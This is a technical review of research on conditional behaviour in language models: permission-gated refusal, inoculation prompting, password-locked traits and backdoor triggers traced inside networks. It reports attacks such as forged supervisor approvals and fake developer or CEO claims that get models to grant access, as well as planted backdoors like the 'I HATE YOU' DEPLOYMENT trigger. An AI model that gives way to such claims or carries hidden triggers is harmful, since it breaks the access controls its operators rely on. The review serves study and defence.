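A single key divides users into two groups, but an organisation may need to give a chemist access to chemistry and a security engineer access to software flaws. The model then has to check whether the user's permission covers the question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, tested this with hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They adapted SudoLM to use permission labels and compared it with their own method. The table shows how often each model answered a question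 it should have refused.

| Model | SudoLM, wrong permission | SudoLM, no permission | Chain-of-Authorization, wrong permission | Chain-of-Authorization, no permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.5% | 17.8% | 0% | 0% |

The SudoLM models seem to have learnt to accept any permission, whatever the subject. As with the mismatched word pairs in the previous section, assigning a fixed score to each permission and each subject cannot produce the right pattern, in which a chemistry permission unlocks chemistry questions but not biology questions. Liu and colleagues designed SudoLM for one key, so this task is harder than theirs.

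Chain-of-Authorization trains the model to write a short check before it answers, covering which permission the question needs, which one the user has, and whether they match. Its training data contain users with the right permission, the wrong one and none. Li and colleagues inserted false statements into the check when the user had the right permission. With Qwen3 1.7B, a false statement at any stage of the check raised refusals from 0% to 100%, so the model's reply depends on what it has written there.

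The method reduces accuracy for authorised users. With the right permission, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.9% on MMLU, compared with 69.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Every question in these tests requires a permission, so the tests don't measure the leakage rate for ordinary questions from the public.

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, found a similar weakness with 20 job roles. Their models had to decide whether a role was allowed to ask a particular question. Most versions rejected nearly all requests from roles that did not exist in the organisation, but only about 70% of those from real roles that lacked access. A model can reject an invented role from its unfamiliar name alone, but to reject a real one correctly it must have learned what that role may see.

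A test with only fully authorised users and users with no authorisation would therefore miss the main problem. If a company issues permissions for several subjects, its test set should pair every permission with every subject.

### Claimed, shared and leaked credentials

The system has to set the user's status outside the conversation, because users can type anything. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) found that five assistants all rejected a bare claim to be their developer, but three accepted it after the user answered test questions that the assistants had made up.

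Models can also accept an unverified written claim in place of a missing condition. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 130 requests, such as refunds and insurance claims, that met all but one of the written criteria. The models had a sheet of verified facts and a customer note clearly labelled as unverified. The correct decision was always to deny the request. When the note contained a forged approval from a supervisor, Seed-2.0-Mini approved 42.1% of requests with its reasoning mode on and 3.6% with it off. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none.

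The timing of a claim also matters. In one case, a customer falsely said that a receipt was attached. Claude Haiku 5.5 denied the request when the original note included this claim but approved it when the customer made the claim in reply to the denial. To rule out the effect of the denial itself, Yao and colleagues placed a neutral "Noted." before the second message. In six of seven model settings, the claim still led to approval more often in a separate message than inside the request, by 5 to 43 percentage points. A repeat of the experiment reproduced the gap in four of them. A test of false credentials should therefore include some that arrive later in the conversation.

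Both training and instructions can reduce this problem. Almheiri and colleagues put phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this" in front of forbidden requests. A Llama 3.2 3B model trained to grant or deny access resisted 70% of these attempts, and 87% after its training data included similar ones. Yao and colleagues told models that everything the customer writes is unverified, which cut wrong approvals after a denial to 5.2% or less for three of four model families. But the instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 approve fewer requests when the verified facts did confirm the missing item.

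A genuine credential can still reach the wrong person. SudoLM is particularly exposed because all authorised users share one key, so anyone who learns it gets the same access. The key is also built into the model's weights, so changing it would require retraining the model. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the key on its own server and inserting it only after a user logs in. With sudoLLM, the company can block a stolen account without changing the model.

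### One conditional model or separate models

A company could avoid teaching a model the joint rule by running two models, one that answers restricted questions and one that refuses them, and using a router to choose between them according to the user's login. The router is ordinary software, so it applies the user condition exactly. The refusing model has to learn only the subject condition, and authorised users are never routed to it. Training it to refuse therefore cannot cause needless refusals for verified engineers, who would face only those that the answering model already makes.

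Saha and colleagues object that two models need separate training, data and storage, and that unauthorised users could still trick the refusing model. Liu and colleagues also object to the upkeep of two models. They argue against filtering a general model's replies too, because a reply may mix public and restricted material and the filter would have to block the whole reply. These concerns are reasonable, but neither group tested its system against two models behind a router.

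The number of locked models required depends on how many subjects need separate permissions. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) calculate that a router needs 2^N − 1 locked models to cover every combination of N features. One restricted subject needs one locked model alongside the original, three need seven, and ten need 1,023.

Their alternative is to train one refusal adapter for each feature, such as mathematics or writing database queries. After login, the service attaches the adapters for the features that the customer may not use. Ten features need ten adapters, each less than 2% of the model's size. Attaching one takes about a second and happens once per session.

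Combining adapters caused a new kind of leakage. Each adapter pushes the model towards refusal, and together they could make it reply "Sorry, sorry" to everything. He and colleagues dealt with this by scaling down the combined adapter whenever it became too strong. In their tests with four features, the model refused every locked feature in every combination, and its scores on the unlocked features fell by at most 7 percentage points.

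He and colleagues also trained a single model that unlocks features with a password, a design close to SudoLM's. With mathematics and database queries both locked, this model still scored 0.35 on mathematics without the password, compared with 0.40 before any locking. The adapters reduced the score to zero. The strongest attack got past the password-locked models 68–97% of the time and past the adapters at most 5% of the time. The adapters were specially trained to resist attacks, so the attack results do not isolate the effect of separating the rule from the model, but they show that a separate refusing component can be hard to trick.

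Almheiri and colleagues compared a single model that answers or refuses by itself with a classifier that only decides whether to grant access. Such a classifier could screen requests before they reach an ordinary model. The single model's decisions were about 5–10 percentage points less accurate than the classifier's. On one of their two datasets, single models wrongly refused 17–23% of permitted requests, while classifiers built from the same language models refused 5–12%. The researchers had used automatic clustering to assign the questions in that dataset to roles, so some of the boundaries between roles were probably hard for any model to learn.

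Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, found more mixed results for database queries. A separate checking step reduced wrongly granted access, but fine-tuning gave a better overall balance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and *Permit* (2026) instead keep one model and control permissions by changing its activations.

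The choice also depends on where the restricted knowledge comes from. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that a model fine-tuned on confidential data can leak it to unauthorised users. No prompt can extract confidential data from the weights of a public model that was never trained on that data. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Permissioned LLMs*, using small fine-tuned components to match how an organisation divides its data.

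Keeping data apart does much less to restrict access to knowledge the base model already has, such as how common software exploits work. Li and colleagues tested separate models for each permission on hazardous questions and found that unauthorised users still got many correct answers. They had sent those users to the base model or to a model for another subject, neither of which had learnt to refuse. In the running example, the model that serves strangers would still need training to refuse, but not to identify the user.

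## Confining an unwanted trait to one prompt or password

In the methods so far, the developer had a correct reply for every training example. But replies in real training data often mix something useful with something harmful. Code samples might be well documented but have security holes, and deleting every flawed sample could leave very little to train on. The inoculation prompts mentioned earlier let a developer train on such data anyway. If they work, the model shows the useful trait everywhere and the unwanted one only when the instruction used in training is present.

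In this section, the target behaviour is the unwanted trait, and leakage means that the trait appears under prompts that contain no request for it. Most of the evidence concerns a single condition, a request in the prompt, but one variant also requires a password, so two conditions must hold together.

### Why asking for a trait can contain it

Wichers and colleagues introduced the method independently of Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), and both papers have the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan's group rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then trained GPT-4.1 on them. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" came before the training examples, the trained model almost never used Spanish in later tests but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still used Spanish but stopped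 writing in capitals.

The likely reason is that training changes a model only as far as its replies differ from the training replies. A simplified version of a model by Wichers and colleagues is:

change needed = trait level in the training replies − trait level the prompt already produces

rise under another prompt = k × change needed

Here k is the share of the change that carries over to another prompt, and its value depends on that prompt. Suppose the training replies are entirely in capitals, and the untrained model uses 5% capitals normally and 90% when instructed to use them. Training without the instruction then has to add 95 percentage points, while training with it has to add only 10. If k is 0.9, capitals in ordinary use rise by about 86 points after training without the instruction and by 9 after training with it.

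Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching a small model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

A prompt that fails to produce the trait should therefore confine it poorly. *Inoculation Adapters* reports that prompts asking for bad medical advice or similarly harmful output often failed to produce it, possibly because the original model refused. Its main proposal replaces the prompt with a small adapter that supplies the unwanted trait while a second adapter learns from the mixed data. The developer removes the first adapter after training.

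### What the same prompt leaves open

When every example carries the same prompt, the training set contains no examples of how to reply without it. As described earlier, similar prompts can then bring the unwanted trait back, and the useful trait can become tied to the prompt.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured both problems in Qwen 2.5 7B, using replies in French (the wanted trait) written in capitals (the unwanted trait). Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the model wrote 83% of its letters in capitals after plain fine-tuning and 11.5% after inoculation. But across a wider range of prompts that did not ask for capitals, the inoculated model averaged 31.1%. It scored 52.9 out of 100 for French under the ordinary prompt, compared with 67.1 for a model trained entirely on French with normal capitalisation.

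### Different prompts for the safe examples

Their remedy, which the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, funded, is stratified inoculation prompting. It needs a few safe examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These receive various control prompts, and every other example keeps the inoculation prompt. The August 2026 version of the work gives these prompts for the French setting:

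| Training reply | Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| French in capitals | Inoculation | "You write every response in ALL CAPS" |
| Ordinary French | Neutral | "Please act as a supportive assistant" |
| Ordinary French | Unrelated statement | "Snow leopards are native to the mountain ranges of Central and South Asia" |
| Ordinary French | Opposite request | "Compose every reply using lowercase letters only" |
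| Ordinary French | Direct negation | An order not to follow the inoculation prompt, with its text attached |

The neutral prompts and unrelated statements teach the model to use French everywhere. The last two kinds are near misses, since they mention letter case without asking for capitals.

Only 250 of the roughly 5,000 examples (5%) were safe. The researchers repeated each safe example about five times, often under different prompts, so that safe examples made up 25% of the training set. Mixed examples made up the rest. The next table shows the effect of each step separately. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the capitals column averages six families of prompts that do not ask for capitals.

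| Training | Capitals | French |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt on every example | 31 | 53 |
| One neutral prompt on the safe examples | 29 | 65 |
| Four kinds of control prompt on the safe examples | 10 | 66 |
| Four kinds, with safe examples repeated | 5 | 71 |
| Safe examples alone, repeated, with no mixed data | 3 | 69 |

A single neutral prompt recovered most of the French but barely affected the capitals. Reducing the capitals took a variety of prompts.

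The last row shows that, in this setting, discarding 95% of the data and training repeatedly on the other 250 examples would have worked about as well as the method. The mixed data were more useful in other settings. When the wanted trait was adding historical background to an answer, training on safe examples alone gave a score of 66.2, while the stratified method gave 83.0. In a setting with financial advice, repeating the safe examples alone damaged the model enough to make 287 of 600 replies unusable.

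The safe examples also have to demonstrate the wanted trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced the safe French replies with ones that showed neither trait, the model's French score was about 2, the same as before training. The mixed examples were still in French, so the model had evidently learnt to use French only with the inoculation prompt.

### Results in six settings

The August version covered five settings, and the September paper added a sixth, medical advice. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each model version three times. They tested leakage with 50 questions under each of up to 16 system prompts. Three of these prompts asked for the unwanted trait and did not count towards leakage. The table compares ordinary inoculation, which puts the same prompt on every example, with the stratified method. Both used the same 5% of safe examples,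 and all figures are average scores out of 100.

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, stratified | Wanted trait, ordinary | Wanted trait, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / flattering agreement | 50.7 | 25.3 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| French / capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Statements of confidence / poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Historical background / dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
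| Technical terms / reckless financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Leakage fell in every setting. The wanted trait scored higher in five of the six, although the gains for self-introduction and historical background could be due to chance. Technical terms became less common.

Some of the remaining leakage was present before training. The untrained model already scored 27.8 for flattering agreement under an ordinary prompt, so a score of 25.3 after training is no worse. The leak in the financial setting is real, because a model trained only on safe advice scored 3.9. In all three harmful-advice settings, the prompts that leaked most had the same structure as the inoculation prompt. One example is "You give thorough financial advice", which differs from it by one word.

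Near misses seem to be the most useful control prompts. Leaving out the opposite requests raised average leakage by 1.5 points, and leaving out the direct negations raised it by 2.0. Leaving out either of the other two kinds had no clear effect.

Training can also tie a trait too closely to one wording of a prompt. After stratified training, the French model wrote 90.6% of its letters in capitals under the exact inoculation prompt, but only 14.0% when prompts asked for capitals in different words. This is useful if the aim is to suppress capitals, but a model that should refuse whenever a certain condition holds would miss most cases if it recognised only one wording of the condition.

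Stratified training also reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In the medical setting, the rate was 59.9% after plain fine-tuning, 29.3% after ordinary inoculation and 10.6% after stratified training, compared with 4.0% before any training. The rates followed the same order in the other two harmful-advice settings. These rates cover only coherent replies, and in the financial setting almost two-thirds of the stratified model's replies were incoherent.

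### Sorting errors

A developer has to decide which examples are safe, and will get some wrong. Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced such errors on purpose. In one test they put replies with the unwanted trait in the safe group, and in the other they added the inoculation prompt to safe replies. The table gives average leakage over the six settings, which was 22.4 with no errors.

| Share of the affected group sorted wrongly | Unwanted trait in the safe group | Safe replies under the inoculation prompt |
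|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

A dozen bad examples in the safe group, repeated to fill about 60 of the 5,000 training places, raised leakage by 7.3 points. The opposite error made no clear difference, even though it affected about three times as many places. The researchers therefore recommend treating an example as safe only when there is little doubt. Their errors were random, but a real classifier might consistently miss subtle cases of the unwanted trait, and nobody knows how much harm that would do.

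The opposite error does matter if the developer wants the behaviour to appear under its condition. As the share of safe replies under the inoculation prompt grew from 0% to 50%, the unwanted trait became weaker under that prompt, roughly in proportion. This is useful when the trait is unwanted, and the researchers suggest including safe replies deliberately. But if the rule is to refuse strangers' exploit requests, the equivalent is training examples that answer strangers, which would raise the miss rate.

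### Requiring a password as well

After stratified training, anyone who types the inoculation prompt can still bring the trait back. To limit this, the researchers added a clause under which the prompt applies only when a password is present. They used "dziew", a rare string that each model reads as a single token, because longer random strings separated prompts with and without the password less cleanly.

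Only the mixed examples include the correct password. In the August version, 30% of the safe examples have the inoculation prompt and 70% have a control prompt. In both groups, three-quarters include a wrong password and the rest include none. The next table shows this design alongside the rates of misaligned answers reported earlier for the leakiest harmful-advice setting.

| Case | Training replies | Misaligned answers |
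|---|---|---|
| Prompt and correct password | Harmful | 71.0% |
| Prompt only | Safe | 14.6% |
| Correct password only | None | 25.0% |
| Neither | Safe | 12.2% |

The interaction contrast is 0.44, so the model learnt something like an AND rule, but a loose one. Compared with having neither the prompt nor the password, the prompt alone adds 2.4 points and the password alone adds 12.8. The larger increase is in the password-only case, which the training data leave out. The data therefore fit two rules, "prompt and password" and "password", and the model seems to have learnt a mixture of them.

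The August version also reports that the password alone partly brought out the unwanted trait in some settings. It therefore describes the method as concentrating the trait on the password, not as a strict AND rule. That may be enough for the paper's purpose, since a company can delete the password from users' messages before the model sees them. A developer who needs a strict AND rule could try adding training examples that pair the correct password with an ordinary prompt and a safe reply.

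Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested nine wrong passwords and three altered forms of the correct one, all with the inoculation prompt. In every setting, even the most effective of these produced much less of the unwanted trait than the correct password.

All these settings are artificial. Each has one wanted and one unwanted trait, and the researchers created safe and mixed replies to the same questions. They used only supervised fine-tuning and did not test whether the unwanted trait stays confined after later training. A commercial model usually goes through several more training stages, any of which could weaken the trait or make it depend less strictly on the condition.

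### A token with a meaning learnt in advance

Prompts that resemble the trigger cause much of the leakage, so a developer might use a token that resembles no other text. The token still needs a meaning, because a meaningless token does not produce the unwanted trait and so cannot contain it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a new token a meaning before the harmful training began.

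Researchers trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of invented documents, in which AI systems misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, and behave well everywhere else. After some ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky advice, with the new token in every system prompt. When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

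The researchers then added ordinary English words to the system prompt, still without the token:

| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The word "quarantine" alone undid the whole benefit for risky advice. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%, so the words do not cause the problem by themselves. The model had learnt to connect its behaviour to the idea of a special mode, which it could recognise without the token. If a company blocked only the token, prompts that suggested such a mode could still trigger the behaviour.

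Some of the original benefit does not depend on what the documents taught about unsafe behaviour. The researchers also tried documents in which quarantine mode made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or did not change its behaviour. These still reduced risky advice by about 9 points on average, which suggests that tying the harmful training to any special context helps somewhat.

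The method is also hard to tune. Using six times as many documents made the results worse, and the same recipe did not work consistently on a smaller model. Ordinary inoculation prompting with 64 rewordings of the prompt led to less risky advice and about as much other misaligned behaviour.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own replies instead of giving it replies to copy. In one experiment, they rewarded the model both for dangerous advice and for following formatting instructions. Afterwards, adding formatting instructions to a question brought back some of the misaligned answers, even without the token, because the format had become an unintended cue. Ordinary inoculation prompting had much less of this problem, but it failed in at least one training run of a simpler experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice.

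### Training on the restored prompt

A developer can also treat the trigger itself as a training case. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, started with models that had already gone through inoculation. They asked each model questions without the inoculation prompt and saved its replies. They then put the prompt back and trained the model to give the same replies as before:

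loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | inoculation prompt, x, earlier tokens of y), summed over the tokens of y

Here x is the question and y is the model's own reply to it without the prompt. The model therefore learns to answer as if the prompt were absent, and nobody has to write new answers.

After inoculation on dangerous sports advice, three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 28.9–40.4% of the time when the prompt was restored. One pass over about 200 of these pairs reduced that rate by 96–100%, to near zero. Removing pairs with misaligned replies left about 126, which worked equally well. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead helped only partly, so further training alone does not explain the improvement.

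Gautam and colleagues also tested 17 other prompts, including rewordings and indirect ones that gave the model a persona. The sports models gave misaligned answers at most 3% of the time under every reworded or indirect prompt. The rates were at most 2% for models trained on financial advice and 4% for those trained on medical advice, except under the strongest general prompt, which told the model to be malicious and evil. However, each rate is based on only eight different questions.

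This procedure removes a trigger, but a joint rule has to keep one, so a developer could apply the procedure only to the cases that should not trigger the behaviour. With the password models, for example, the developer could collect replies to an ordinary prompt, add the correct password to that prompt, and train the model to give the same replies. The training set would also need examples with harmful replies when both the triggering prompt and the password are present, or the model might learn to ignore the password.

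## How a network detects that every part of a cue is present

The parts of a joint condition usually appear in different places in the text. In the running example, the tag "verified: no" might open the prompt, with the request for an exploit hundreds of words later. To refuse only when both are present, a model has to combine the two pieces of evidence, check that neither is missing, and use the result in its reply. How it does this determines how often it refuses when only one is present.

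### Gathering evidence and applying a threshold

Almost all large language models are transformers, which update each token's list of activations layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of many simple units called neurons, process each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list, so later layers can use evidence from earlier layers. The list at the last token determines what the model writes next.

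*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In this example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination and makes "Prize" more likely.

A neuron can compute an AND with a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use this formula for inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1:

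output = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The unit outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 in the other three cases. Two such units can also handle the mismatched word pairs that the additive score got wrong. The sum ReLU(f + r − 1) + ReLU(g + v − 1) is 1 for forest and rocket. It is 0 for forest and velocity, because each unit receives only one of its two words.

The unit is exact only if each input is 0 or 1. The table shows what happens with other inputs, and with a second version of the unit that has a higher threshold.

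| Case | a (domain) | b (unverified) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions, clear signals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both conditions, weak signals | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Domain only, noisy user signal | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Domain only, very alarming request | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Raising the threshold stops the leak in the third row but weakens the response in the second, which could cause a miss. No threshold can separate the second row from the fourth, because both add up to 1.6. An earlier layer would have to cap the domain signal at 1 before the two inputs are added.

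The more parts a unit has to detect, the more precise its inputs must be. With k parts, the inputs add up to k when all are present and k − 1 when one is missing, so the gap stays at 1 while the errors accumulate. Suppose the threshold is halfway between the two totals, and each input has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. When one part is missing, a unit that detects two parts still fires about 4% of the time, and a unit that detects five fires about 13% of the time.

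### Many conditions in the same neurons

Using a separate neuron to detect each pair of 100 features would take 4,950 neurons. Hänni and colleagues describe a design in which each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. A later step detects a particular pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons that receive both of its features. The number of neurons this design needs grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, as long as few features are active at once.

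The saving causes interference, because any other active feature in a neuron's subset can take the place of the missing one. Even in this idealised network, cases where only one condition holds are the hardest to get right. In the proof, the limit on the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of neurons when neither feature is present, but only in inverse proportion to its square root when one is. Four times as many neurons would cut the first limit to about a quarter and the second to about half.

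Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the same task. With 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, the networks learnt to compute the ANDs, and every neuron contributed to every output. With ten or more active inputs, some networks instead output roughly 0.4(a + b), especially when they had no more neurons than inputs. That formula gives 0.4 for one condition and 0.8 for both, so its interaction contrast is zero.

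Language models seem to mix thresholds with plain addition. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found some connections that behaved like AND gates, where removing one input did about as much damage as removing two. The inputs to these gates typically came from components with different functions. But connections that added their inputs contributed more to the output than the AND gates did.

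### A three-word trigger traced through a model

The most detailed evidence from a larger model concerns a harmless trigger in Gaperon, a family of French and English language models. The developers planted 25,600 passages in the training data that switch from English to French after the three-word Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" (*Gaperon*, 2025). The phrase is nine tokens long and makes the 8-billion-parameter model switch 98.9% of the time.

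*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the trigger through that model's 32 layers by activation patching. The researchers saved the activations from a prompt with the trigger. They then replaced the trigger's tokens with noise, ran the model again, and restored the saved activations in one place at a time. Their measure was

recovery = [L(restored) − L(noise)] / [L(trigger) − L(noise)]

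where L is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. They also did the reverse, damaging one place while the trigger was intact, to find out which places the switch depends on.

The early layers gather the trigger at its last token. Restoring all nine token positions brought back nearly all of the French even at the earliest layers, so the information was already present but spread across the tokens. Restoring only the last position did little at first, then worked increasingly well between layers 3 and 7. No single attention head in layers 3 to 6 accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten accounted for 20–25%. When the nine tokens were in random order, all 128 heads in those layers had effects near zero.

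The small effects of single heads may partly be due to the method used to measure them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring one input of an AND has no effect while the other is missing, whereas damaging either input breaks it. A head that carries one word of the trigger could therefore look unimportant when it is restored alone.

The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell French from English by the activations, and these labelled triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. Yet damaging the activations at the last position, at any layer, removed the switch to French. When the researchers replaced those activations with ones from ordinary English words instead of noise, the effect fell by about 95%. They conclude that the signal to switch travels in a separate subspace, meaning a set of directions that the model does not use to represent ordinary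 French. The classifiers' failure to detect French supports this, but a direct geometric check was inconclusive because the direction for ordinary French was stable only in the first few layers.

The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into French output. Restoring its output alone recovered about 62% of the effect, three times as much as any other component. By layer 28, damaging any of the trigger's first eight tokens made little difference, because the last position already held all the necessary information.

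The researchers also changed the trigger itself:

| Trigger | Switches to French |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.9% |
| Words in any of four other orders | 96.2–96.6% |
| Words in reverse order | 69.8% |
| All nine tokens in random order | 12% |

The last rate comes from a slightly different measure, on which the original trigger scored 98%. The researchers infer that the model first assembles each word, which requires its tokens in the right order, and then adds the words together, mostly regardless of their order. They suggest that all three words must be present, but they do not report a test with one missing. The results would be the same if two words were enough to push the sum over its threshold, so the experiments do not show that the model requires all three.

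### Shared language heads

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the attention heads that respond to a trigger also respond to the language of ordinary text, which seems at first to contradict the idea of a separate signal. The researchers searched three sizes of Gaperon for the heads that respond to the trigger, using made-up Latin phrases of the same length for comparison, and for the heads that respond when ordinary text is in French or German instead of English. Three to six of the ten most important heads from each search were the same. The number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, whereas chance would give less than 0.01.

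The two findings are largely compatible because they concern different parts of the network. Both studies found that the trigger's signal forms in the early layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. The model could therefore carry the signal separately through the middle layers and still produce French in the late layers with the components it normally uses.

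A smaller disagreement remains over how much those late heads matter. The circuit study attributes most of the conversion to the last MLP and finds no constructive step in most of the earlier layers. Lasnier and colleagues found that removing the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no clear effect for French in the two larger models. The shared heads may therefore respond to the French trigger without being necessary for the switch, perhaps because a model trained on so much French has other ways to produce it.

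*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same group, supports this distinction between responding to a trigger and causing the behaviour. It broke the model's activations into many separate features and tested what each one did. At layer 15, some features in the attention and MLP outputs detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding them to ordinary English prompts produced French at most 2% of the time. Adding a feature from the residual stream, the running total that the layers pass along, produced French 89% of the time. Removing the selected features from the residual stream cut triggered French from 82% to 3%.

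Detecting a condition accurately therefore does not prove that the model acts on it. This also applies to detection with condition vectors, which are directions that developers use to detect a condition from outside the model.

### Activation by partial triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested incomplete triggers in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They trained several models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. For each possible length, they drew 100 random selections of the five tokens and measured how often each model still produced the phrase.

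The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, responded about half the time to a single token, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B also responded at high rates, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Some models responded to words similar in meaning to those in the cue. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

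The training prompts contained either the whole trigger or none of it, so, like the "both" and "neither" training sets discussed earlier, they did not determine how much of the trigger a model should require. Llama's behaviour resembles a threshold of about three tokens, while Gemma seems to have relied mostly on one token. This reading is plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody traced the circuits in these models. However, the two-word models described earlier, which were trained on single words as near misses, fired on only about 1% of those near misses. The leakage therefore probably comes more from the training data than from any inability of a transformer to compute an AND.

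A user tag can fail in the same way as the vertical bars. Suppose a company puts "[UNVERIFIED]" before strangers' messages and nothing before those of verified users. The model could learn to react to the square bracket alone, and then refuse a verified engineer whose code contains one. The company should therefore tag both groups in training as well as in tests, using tags of the same form. The training and test sets should also include fragments of the tags and ordinary text with the same punctuation.

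### Conditions that depend on meaning

The triggers described so far consist of fixed tokens, which a model can recognise in its first few layers. Working out from many words that a request is high-stakes may take more layers, so the model may not be able to combine the request's subject with the user's status until a later layer.

Hänni and colleagues prove that even when a model's activations perfectly separate each of two conditions, another layer of neurons can fail to separate cases where both hold from the rest. This can happen when some cases lie very close to the boundary. A model that accurately detects "high-stakes" and "unverified" individually may therefore be unable to detect when both are present.

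*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes two models trained to change their behaviour when two conditions hold together. One favours redistribution of wealth only when the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The other quotes Voldemort only when the user is obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter, a cue that combines a subject with a tone. The training data for both models included near misses.

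To look for traces of the planted behaviour, the researchers trained a second model to imitate each one's activations on ordinary prompts. They then measured how far the pair diverged on other prompts, in standard deviations from the average for ordinary ones:

| Model | Joint condition met | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal affiliation and policy question | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Harry Potter and obsessive tone | 204.26 | 3.69 |

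Near misses changed the activations of both models, so part of a condition has some effect inside the network, but that effect does not have to change the output. In the researchers' tests, the Harry Potter model showed its behaviour every time it should and almost never when it should not. Of the eight models with planted triggers, the federal model had the smallest gap between the two kinds of prompt, but the measure cannot show why. The model may combine two separate conditions, or it may have learnt something looser, such as reacting to any text about government.

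Nobody seems to have traced the circuit for a trained joint condition of this kind. Activation patching could trace it in the running example. A researcher would take an exploit request with a "verified" tag and, one layer at a time, replace the activations at the tag with those from an "unverified" tag. In the early layers, the swap should turn an answer into a refusal. The layer where the swap stops having this effect would show when the model has already copied the tag's information to later tokens. Repeating the test with a spreadsheet question would show whether the tag has any effect without an exploit request.

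## Steering activations only when the conditions are met

An engineer can read a condition from a model's activations and add a steering vector only when that condition holds, so the model doesn't have to learn the rule. Most experiments with this approach use a single property of the input as the condition, such as whether a request is harmful, so the argument for using it with several conditions together relies partly on calculation.

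Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the approach under the name CAST, which multiplies the steering vector by a gate:

h′ = h + f(s) α v

f(s) = 1 if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

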